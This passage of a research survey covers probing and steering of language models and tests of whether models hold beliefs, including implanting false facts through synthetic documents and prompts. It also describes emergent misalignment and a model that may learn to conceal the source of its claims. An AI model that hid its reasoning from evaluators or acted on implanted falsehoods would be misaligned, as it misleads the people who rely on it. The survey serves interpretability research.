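Steering requires a direction, and the two usual choices are the probe's weights w and the difference between the classes' average activations. Both can separate the classes well and still point in different directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and n, where s is +1 when the fact holds and −1 when it doesn't, and n is random noise that averages zero. The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so w = (1, −1) and the score is exactly s. But the average activations for the two classes are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference lies along the first coordinate. Steering along w also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the fact.

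*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general rule for a common type of linear probe, whose direction w is the difference between the class averages multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within the classes. This multiplication corrects for noise that the difference between averages ignores, so both directions are worth testing. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) adds a third kind of direction, found by direct optimisation, and scales every vector to length 1 to make the comparison fair.

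The next choice is the dose. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set it as a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Here d is the chosen direction. With c = 0.1, an activation of length 200 moves by 20. Many studies instead add a fixed multiple of the raw vector, which gives each model a different dose. Across the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues tested, the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's. As they increased the dose, the effect grew and then shrank, because strong steering degraded the output. The effect also depended heavily on the layer. They therefore chose the layer and dose using some concepts and measured the effect on others.

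The activation itself can also determine the steering strength. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces the component along one concept's vector with an equally large component along another's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead picks the strength that changes next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount.

The researcher then steers along the probe's direction to test whether a change there is enough to alter the model's behaviour, or ablates the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

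Researchers repeat the intervention with random directions of equal length to find out how much any push of that size would change the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the outputs of four models were sensitive to movement along only a few directions, equivalent to about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Most random directions therefore do very little, and a probe's direction can beat them without carrying the right information. Comparing the probe's direction with a direction for something else is a harder test. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, a direction for Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither.

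Researchers also need to check that the replies stay coherent. If steering reduces a model to guessing on a yes/no task, about half of its answers will change.

Finally, they should compare the new behaviour with what the model does when the fact really differs, as Sobotka and colleagues did in the strategic games. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes an experiment with an even more specific prediction, in which researchers write a different value into the model's activations and the model then applies a known rule to it. If the rule were "add 2", changing 3 to 5 should change the result from 5 to 7. A general disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly 7. For ordinary steering vectors, the same paper includes a test in which the added vector is only as large as the natural difference between the activations on two prompts.

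### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given input. The probe's score is roughly f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …, so a feature contributes only if it is active and its direction is aligned with the probe's.

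The probe was the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, applied to Gemma-2-9B. Even when the model was instructed to judge statements incorrectly, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how much a small change in each feature would change the margin between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though about 2 would be expected by chance.

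The researchers then removed features from the activations. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The replies were always a valid "True" or "False". When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features, so the shared features' lead over the probe-only features was much smaller.

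The table compares sets of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the margin, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

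Alignment alone is a poor guide to what the probe reads, because an aligned feature adds nothing to the score when its strength is zero. The first row takes strength into account, and its 16 features changed both the score and the answers the most. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing those features. The model does seem to depend on this direction. The study's warning against judging a probe by the geometry of its weights is narrower than its title suggests.

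It is less clear that the model depends on the direction for information about truth. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. These figures imply that about 74 flips made a right answer wrong and 16 did the reverse, so most were on true statements. This could happen because the removed features carried evidence of truth, or because the removal lowered every margin by the same amount. The model had been told to answer incorrectly, so its margins were probably lowest on true statements, and those answers would flip first under a uniform drop. Comparing how well the margins ranked true and false statements before and after the removal would help to decide between these explanations.

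### Restricting probes to directions that have an effect

Shafran and Geva explain why steering along a readable direction can have little effect, or even the opposite of the intended one. They measure how much a small added vector v raises the total probability of the words that express a concept:

change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the approximate change in each token's score, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are computed over all tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability.

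The first factor, capacity, is large if the vector changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. Raising a token's score by 1 increases its probability to 0.73 if it was 0.50, but only to 0.027 if it was 0.01. So a weak steering effect can mean that the concept doesn't fit the text. The third factor, alignment, is high if the vector raises the scores of the concept's tokens more than those of other tokens.

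Alignment varies with the context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers steered towards "green". The output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the last token as at earlier positions. But the estimated effect of steering was 3.2 times as large at the word "green" as at the last token, because the alignment was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the last token.

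Across 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely.

Shafran and Geva then trained what they call causal probes. For each concept, they found the directions to which the output was most sensitive and restricted the probe to those. With 128 directions out of several thousand dimensions, median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The median steering score, which combines how strongly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, rose by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. But causal probes often only matched the difference between averages, which is simpler to compute.

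Most of what the ordinary probes detected could therefore also be read from directions that affect the output. This doesn't validate the ordinary probes, because the restriction removes the parts of a probe's direction that have no effect. Success with a causal probe also doesn't show that the model was using the concept before it was steered. And these concepts were things a text can express, such as trust, so getting the model to write more about them is different from changing its judgement about a fact.

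### A probe for medical errors

Steering can also change many answers without improving them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to medical exam questions. Some of these errors were on questions that the model answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, a pattern Liu calls overthinking. A probe on the last token of the response distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, which is weak because always choosing the more common type would give 66.7%. The abstract describes the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the body reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

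Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model, using the probe's weights, differences between averages and several layers at once. None reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering was no more helpful on questions where the probe was more confident (correlation −0.002, p = 0.97).

Steering altered 38% to 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined more closely, so a lack of changes does not explain the low correlation. But a probe this weak would probably correlate poorly with the effect of steering even if the model used the signal. Steering from the start may also have come too early. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 54.4% before the model began its response, so most of the signal appeared while the model was writing.

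The larger problem is that the direction doesn't specify a better answer. It separates right answers from one kind of wrong answer, but the right option differs from question to question, and a single vector can't encode them all. Steering has an obvious expected result when a probe reads whether a statement is true, but here it is unclear how steering should change the model's behaviour if the model does use the signal.

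Other tests suggest that the direction plays some role in the model's answers. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the error signal overlaps with information needed for the task, but adds that the direction may be necessary for correct reasoning. A small nonlinear network, trained on the same labels to edit the activations, raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. So some edits at that layer may help even though fixed vectors failed.

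Liu also ran a positive control, an intervention that should succeed if the code is correct. The same code raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline requests from 4 to 9. This makes a programming error unlikely, though refusing a request is much simpler than correcting a chain of medical reasoning.

### Changing a decision before the model reasons

The clearest successes come from probes that predict what the model is about to do. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with up to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Their probes read the activation at the last token before the model started to reason. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the probes predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88 for logic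 puzzles, where the models generally needed their reasoning most.

The researchers then added the probe's direction at every later token. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding control vectors of equal length at right angles to it. The flip rate for the control vectors levelled off around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The difference was greatest in the two largest models, mostly because the control vectors affected them less. At high steering strengths, more and more replies had no readable answer. The flip rates exclude these replies, so at high strengths they cover only the cases in which the model still functioned.

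Guessing can't explain all of the flips. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and then called a sentence about him shooting a free throw plausible. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest testing it by stopping the steering before the final answer. In the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, steering had almost no effect, even on a task where the probe's AUROC was above 0.9. In such models, the final answer may depend more on the written reasoning, as the grid-world experiments with the same model also suggested.

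Steering did work on two other reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. Predictions made before the first word of reasoning had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. They steered the models with the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before other replies. Each figure below is the share of 100 new cases in which the largest dose changed the model's decision.

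| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, the rates were only 18% to 29%. They may have been lower because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered at every token, and the model writes far fewer tokens when it doesn't reason first. As a control, they steered with a true/false direction of similar size from an unrelated logic task. It changed none of the decisions, which is better evidence than a comparison with random vectors would be.

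One example shows why the comparison with a real change matters. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it set the volume to 100. A model that had a music player would have called it. In this case, steering seems to have made the model more inclined to call some tool, without making it believe that it had a suitable one.

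Both studies labelled their training examples by what the model went on to do, so their probes read an upcoming decision. It is less surprising that steering along these probes' directions can change the decision than it would be if the probes had been trained on facts about the world.

### What each result supports

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Steering changes behaviour as a real change in the fact would, and control directions don't | The model can use information along this direction, at this layer and on these inputs |
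| Steering pushes answers one way, whatever the fact | The direction affects the output, perhaps only by favouring one answer |
| Control directions work as well, or replies become incoherent | None about the fact |
| Ablation changes behaviour, and random ablations don't | The model needs something along this direction, which may not be the labelled fact |
| Steering has no effect, but a positive control works | The effect of this intervention is below some limit |

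Researchers should state the limit in the last row. Small doses of steering made none of the 1,000 false answers from Jayabahu's reward-trained model truthful, so he could say with 95% confidence that the true rate of such changes was at most 0.3%. The model never answered truthfully without steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

Two problems remain even in a careful test. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information, or the intervention may have used the wrong layer, dose or direction. Later parts of the model can also counteract the change, as Liu notes, citing McKenzie and colleagues (2026). If the behaviour does change, the intervention may have pushed the model into a state it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found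 that several common methods move activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model then behaves as intended. Small doses should reduce this risk. Another approach, from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), is to move activations along a curved surface fitted to the natural ones instead of in a straight line.

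## Can a model's later reasoning show what it believes?

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but researchers can also look for a belief in the model's later reasoning. Someone who believes that a road is flooded leaves home earlier, even if nobody mentions the flood. If a model believes a fact, that belief should likewise affect answers and decisions that don't refer to the fact.

### The closed bridge

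Suppose a model has read, in its training data or its prompt, that a certain bridge is closed. Driving from the hospital to the airport takes 10 minutes over the bridge and 35 minutes by the detour. Researchers could test the model in four ways:

- ask whether the bridge is open
- ask for a route from the hospital to the airport
- ask how long it takes to drive a patient to the airport
- wait until the model says that the bridge is closed, then reply that many locals disagree

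| Direct question | Route | Travel time | After the challenge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Detour | 35 minutes | Still closed | The model believes it, or consistently acts as if it did |
| Closed | Bridge | 10 minutes | Either | The model has learned to repeat the claim but doesn't use it |
| Closed | Detour | 10 minutes | Still closed | The model uses the fact but missed one inference |
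| Closed | Detour | 35 minutes | Open | The model was going along with the claim, or held it weakly |
| Open | Detour | 35 minutes | Open | The fact affects the model's plans, but the model denies it |

Researchers need two comparisons to interpret these answers. The original model may prefer the detour anyway, so they have to ask it the same questions. Some models give up almost any claim when challenged, so researchers should also challenge the model on facts it certainly knows.

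### Implanting false facts with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran tests like these on models in which they had tried to implant false facts. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model first writes a detailed description of a world where the false fact is true. It then plans, writes and revises news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep the trained model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

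They compared this with two other methods. One was a system prompt asserting the fact, the most convincing of 20 that Claude wrote. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a property, for example to link the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly. For the cake example, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both prompting and document training made the models use most of the false facts in such tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others.

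The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what they actually believed. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that repeated the fact, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it, except when it was absurd. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues point out that current training may not teach models to question their beliefs in this way.

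They used 24 facts of four kinds. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment on whether a probe could distinguish the implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model.

| Kind of fact | Example | Kept under challenge | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
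| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Two of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less reliably | Yes |

The results for recent events are hard to interpret because, even before any training, the model often gave answers consistent with the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, and the false version was usually that the event hadn't happened. A Claude model judged the answers, and the rates exclude those it found ambiguous.

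Direct questions alone would not have revealed some of the differences. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the models did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Similarly, a model in the bridge example would plan the detour but then correct a newspaper report of the closure.

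### What probes read in the implanted models

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe classified the false version of most facts as true and the true version as false. The prompted models abandoned the false facts when challenged, so this reading did not mean that they would defend them.

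For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The training labels marked the implanted falsehoods as false, so the probe could use any linear difference between them and true statements, and it detected one for most of the implanted falsehoods.

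A probe's ability to separate implanted false facts from true ones doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false ones. Including implanted true facts stops the probe from succeeding merely by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents. But the documents about false facts contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and part of the probe's direction responded to how normal a text seemed. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios, which would fit a model that treats the implanted facts as suppositions. Either response could explain the probe's success.

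### False facts in the prompt

A model can also draw the right conclusions from a fact it only supposes. If the prompt says the bridge is closed, a sensible model will plan a detour whether or not it believes the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any fact in a marked field of its prompt as its own knowledge.

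Researchers generated documents about thousands of false facts and put each fact in a field before its document. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the documents, then tested it with new facts in the field. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source in either its reasoning or its answer. On simple questions, the reported rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These figures may include some answers that cite the prompt, since an appendix gives a rate of about 0.54 for 100 facts when such answers are excluded.

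This measure counts only answers that use a fact without mentioning its source. In another experiment, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. A model that cites the prompt may still believe the fact, since people can say where they learned something they believe. But it may also just be following the prompt.

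One transcript shows how hard the distinction is to judge. The prompt claimed that Mark Zuckerberg invented the programming language Python in 2015, and the question asked how many years after Facebook's founding this was, "based on this account". The model answered 11 years. The judge counted this as belief without citation, although the model's reasoning included the phrase "as per the given account". The question invited the model to assume the claim, so the correct subtraction is weak evidence that the model believed it.

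On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on one fact each. It was weaker when a user repeatedly contradicted it. The researchers then rewarded it for acting on the facts without naming the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

To get evidence that didn't depend on the model's wording, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer would make more likely in the output. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among these. The original model's activations produced many more of them when the field contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, false facts produced about as few as true facts did.

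This result favours belief over conscious compliance, but training may have weakened the model's association with words for falsehood without changing what it accepts. The trained models' counts were also lower than the original model's when the false statements were in the prompt but outside the marked field, so part of the drop was not specific to facts in the field. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model believes what it is told about its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, because they measured only behaviour for those facts.

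### When a model plays a character

A character can have beliefs that the model doesn't share. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. The main test statements were false claims that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The comparison statements were false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

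They used four methods to produce the characters:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life
- finetuning on 300 answers in character
- Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer answers that follow a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

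For the behavioural tests, the researchers started each conversation with the model asserting a false claim. They then either wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They scaled the probe readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Change in probe reading | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
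|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model finetuned on in-character answers identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, so the low defence rate doesn't mean it failed to take on the role. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. Models given only a prompt or examples defended even fewer claims. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it treats as true.

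The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The probe change for emergent misalignment comes from statements such as denials of historical atrocities, while its behavioural rates cover 13 categories of statement. For Open Character Training, the paper also reports 0.124 as the difference between the claims a character would accept and those it would reject, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, the layer used for emergent misalignment, this difference is 0.201.

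A defence rate also doesn't measure belief directly. The misaligned Llama model defended only 35% of ordinary true statements, compared with 56% of the false ones, but it presumably still believed most ordinary truths. The challenge therefore measures how readily a model backs down on a subject, which can depend on its training as well as its beliefs.

Sturgeon and colleagues also have doubts about their probe, which may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Historical misconceptions could then score higher than other falsehoods because they sound plausible. They found that the direction separating accepted from rejected claims was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which rules out a simple overlap between the two but doesn't show what the truth direction tracks. They also trained the probe on plain text, and on Llama its accuracy in chat format fell to chance at layers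 24 to 30, so the layer 56 results are more reliable than the layer 30 ones.

In Llama, part of the measured effect of role-play didn't depend on the character. Giving the model examples lowered the readings for all kinds of statement, but less for claims the character would accept. This difference was 0.88 on the probe's original scale when the examples were facts about the character's own life, and 0.67 when they were facts about the other characters' lives. In Qwen, facts about the other characters' lives produced no such difference.

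These small changes contrast with the inverted readings that Slocum and colleagues got from prompts. The type of prompt may explain the difference, since they argued for a specific false fact, whereas a Darwin prompt gives the model an identity and leaves it to infer his views on the aether. Longer role-play can also have a larger effect, as in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma. The readings shifted similarly when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness.

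### Moving a premise inside the model

The same kind of test applies to probe readings. If the reading for one sentence changes, the reading for a sentence that follows from it should change too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the hypothesis is that the answer is December. The prompt labels each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activation at the hypothesis's label.

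The text of the premises had a large effect on probe readings. In Llama 2 7B, one probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.92 after premises that supported them and 0.10 after premises that contradicted them.

The researchers then changed the activations in Llama 2 13B without changing the text. They shifted the activations at the labels of premises marked "correct" towards "false" along a truth direction, by the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. The readings fell for entailed hypotheses, by about ten percentage points at most, and rose for contradicted ones.

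The two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions, whereas both would have moved towards "false" if later tokens had just copied the shift from the premise. The model therefore seems to use the premise's position along the direction when it evaluates the hypothesis. But the measured effect is another probe reading, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

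Irrelevant context also affected the readings. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences. For one probe trained without premises, random characters changed the reading 1.04 times as much as the real premises did on average, and unrelated sentences 0.90 times as much. For a probe of the same type trained with premises, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.58. In the bridge example, researchers would therefore have to compare the effect of the closure notice with that of an equally long irrelevant notice, such as one about a library's opening hours.

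Another test checked whether the readings follow the prompt's label for a premise or the model's own view of it. If the model accepts the label, a supporting premise labelled "incorrect" should not make the hypothesis more likely. If it relies on its own view, the label should make no difference. The Llama 2 7B probe that gave 0.92 after supporting premises gave 0.60 when they were labelled incorrect, which is between the two predictions. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the readings followed the labels more closely in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. A reading for a conclusion can therefore reflect a premise that the model has accepted only for the sake of the prompt.

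### Missing inferences and convincing acts

A model may also believe a fact and fail to draw the conclusion. It could know that the bridge is closed and still answer "10 minutes" because it remembers the usual driving time. This kind of failure probably explains part of the belief-action gap in the strategic games. One way to check is to say in the question that the bridge is closed and ask for the travel time again. If the model still says 10 minutes, its first answer was not evidence that it thought the bridge was open.

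The opposite error is to mistake pretence for belief. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They take this as evidence that the models trained on documents were not just pretending. But the untrained model was following an explicit instruction that it could set aside, and a model that learned to pretend during training would have no such instruction.

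In a closer test of whether a model had only learned to pretend, the researchers trained one on conversations whose system prompt said that the facts were false and told it to act as if they were true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer answered as if the facts were true, so the pretence depended on the instruction. Models trained instead on documents labelled as false still accepted the more plausible facts, although they could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

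A model that had learned to play a role without any such instruction could still pass every test in the bridge example. Open Character Training may have produced something like this, since the researchers kept the character prompt in place during testing and a good portrayal of Darwin would include defending the aether. Implanted facts can't settle how well the tests distinguish belief from acting. Researchers know which fact they tried to implant, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the model believes it requires essentially the same methods as checking for any other belief.

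## When probe, answer and action disagree, which counts as the belief?

In the previous section's tests, a belief is something that affects many of a model's answers and decisions. Other researchers use the word for whatever a probe can read from the activations. The choice of definition matters mainly when the probe, the answers and the actions disagree, because what counts as the model's belief then depends on it.

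Suppose the bridge from the previous section really is closed. Someone asks a model that has read the notice whether the bridge is open, and then asks it for a route. The readings could disagree in these ways:

| Case | Probe reading | Answer | Route | Comparable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden closure | Closed | Open | Bridge | A probe detected medical hazards that Qwen's advice didn't flag |
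| Ignored closure | Closed | Closed | Bridge | A model moved towards walls in the grid world that it had reported correctly |
| Unexplained detour | Near chance | Unreliable | Detour | Models played well in the three-hop games, though probes could hardly identify the opponent's type |

### A representation that does the work of a belief

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a fact, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that some theories of representation start from this relation, which would explain why probes matter. Its example is a probe by Li and colleagues that read the state of a game board from a model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

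Carrying information isn't enough for belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) notes that tracks in the snow carry information about the animals that passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about them. Beliefs can also be false, whereas for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that a bridge is closed only if the bridge is closed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a fuller account would have to identify the states that carry the content, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and describe their causal role inside the model.

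Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns requirements like these into three conditions that researchers can test with probes:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A probe shows this by predicting the property on new examples.
- Use: the model uses this information for its task. To test this, researchers remove the information from an activation, leave everything else in place, and check whether performance falls in the expected way.
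- Misrepresentation: the activation could be wrong about the property. To test this, researchers correct the information on an input where the model failed, and check whether the output improves.

If a model uses a piece of information, removing it should change the output in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it was using information about grammatical number, removing that information should bring the two verbs close to 50% each. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but the model would still be treating the subject as singular.

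Nobody knows how the rest of a model decodes an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for that decoding. The intervention has to make the readings of every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the readings of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

Researchers include the misrepresentation condition because they want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth could assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

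They propose four conditions of their own for a belief-like representation. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | True beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | The readings are consistent, don't change when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to combinations such as "P and Q" | Otherwise there is no single view of the world to attribute to the model |
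| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer |
| Use | The model tends to use the representation as a belief when it determines its output | Beliefs guide action |

Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be accurate rather than reasonable, because accuracy is easier to test and explains success better. Requiring reasonable beliefs might be more appealing on purely philosophical grounds, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They apply the accuracy requirement only to suitable questions, just as an interpreter of an unknown language would begin with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later.

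The uniformity criterion is mainly useful to researchers. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it had beliefs in some sense, but not that it had a single representation of them.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because the expected effect depends on what the model is trying to do. An honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from knowing that a bridge is closed, but they will say different things about it. In some simple cases, the prediction is clear. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which to take out into the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

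### The best estimate a probe can find

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear probe recovers from the activations that feed into the model's choice. They judge these beliefs mainly by accuracy, because they set the opponent's strategy in the game and so know it exactly. Other conditions for belief are useful when researchers lack reliable labels. Game theory also separates inferring a hidden fact from choosing an action, and their definition lets them measure the two steps independently. They say that they don't mean belief in the sense used in philosophy of mind, and that the definition doesn't assume the model uses the estimate.

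The definition is clear, but it makes beliefs depend on the probe. If a probe trained on twice as much data reads the opponent's strategy more accurately, the definition implies that the model's belief has improved, even though the model hasn't changed.

Treating the probe reading as the belief also makes some false beliefs hard to detect. Suppose a model reads a notice that a bridge is closed, then a false rumour that it has reopened. The model accepts the rumour and plans accordingly, but the notice has left a trace in its activations. A probe trained to predict the truth will learn to use that trace if doing so improves its accuracy. The model would then count as believing that the bridge is closed, whatever it says or does.

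### Patterns of speech and action

An older tradition identifies beliefs by what a person says and does, without looking inside their head. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Frank Ramsey measures the strength of a belief by how far someone is prepared to act on it. For example, the less sure a traveller is of the right road at a crossroads, the further they will walk across the fields to ask for directions. Ramsey and later decision theorists showed how to derive both beliefs and desires from a sufficiently consistent set of preferences.

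Donald Davidson extended the idea to speech. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), an interpreter works out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of their words together, assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief reliably predicts its behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), counts a wider range of dispositions as part of believing. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed will tend to say so, to avoid it, and to feel surprised on seeing a car cross it.

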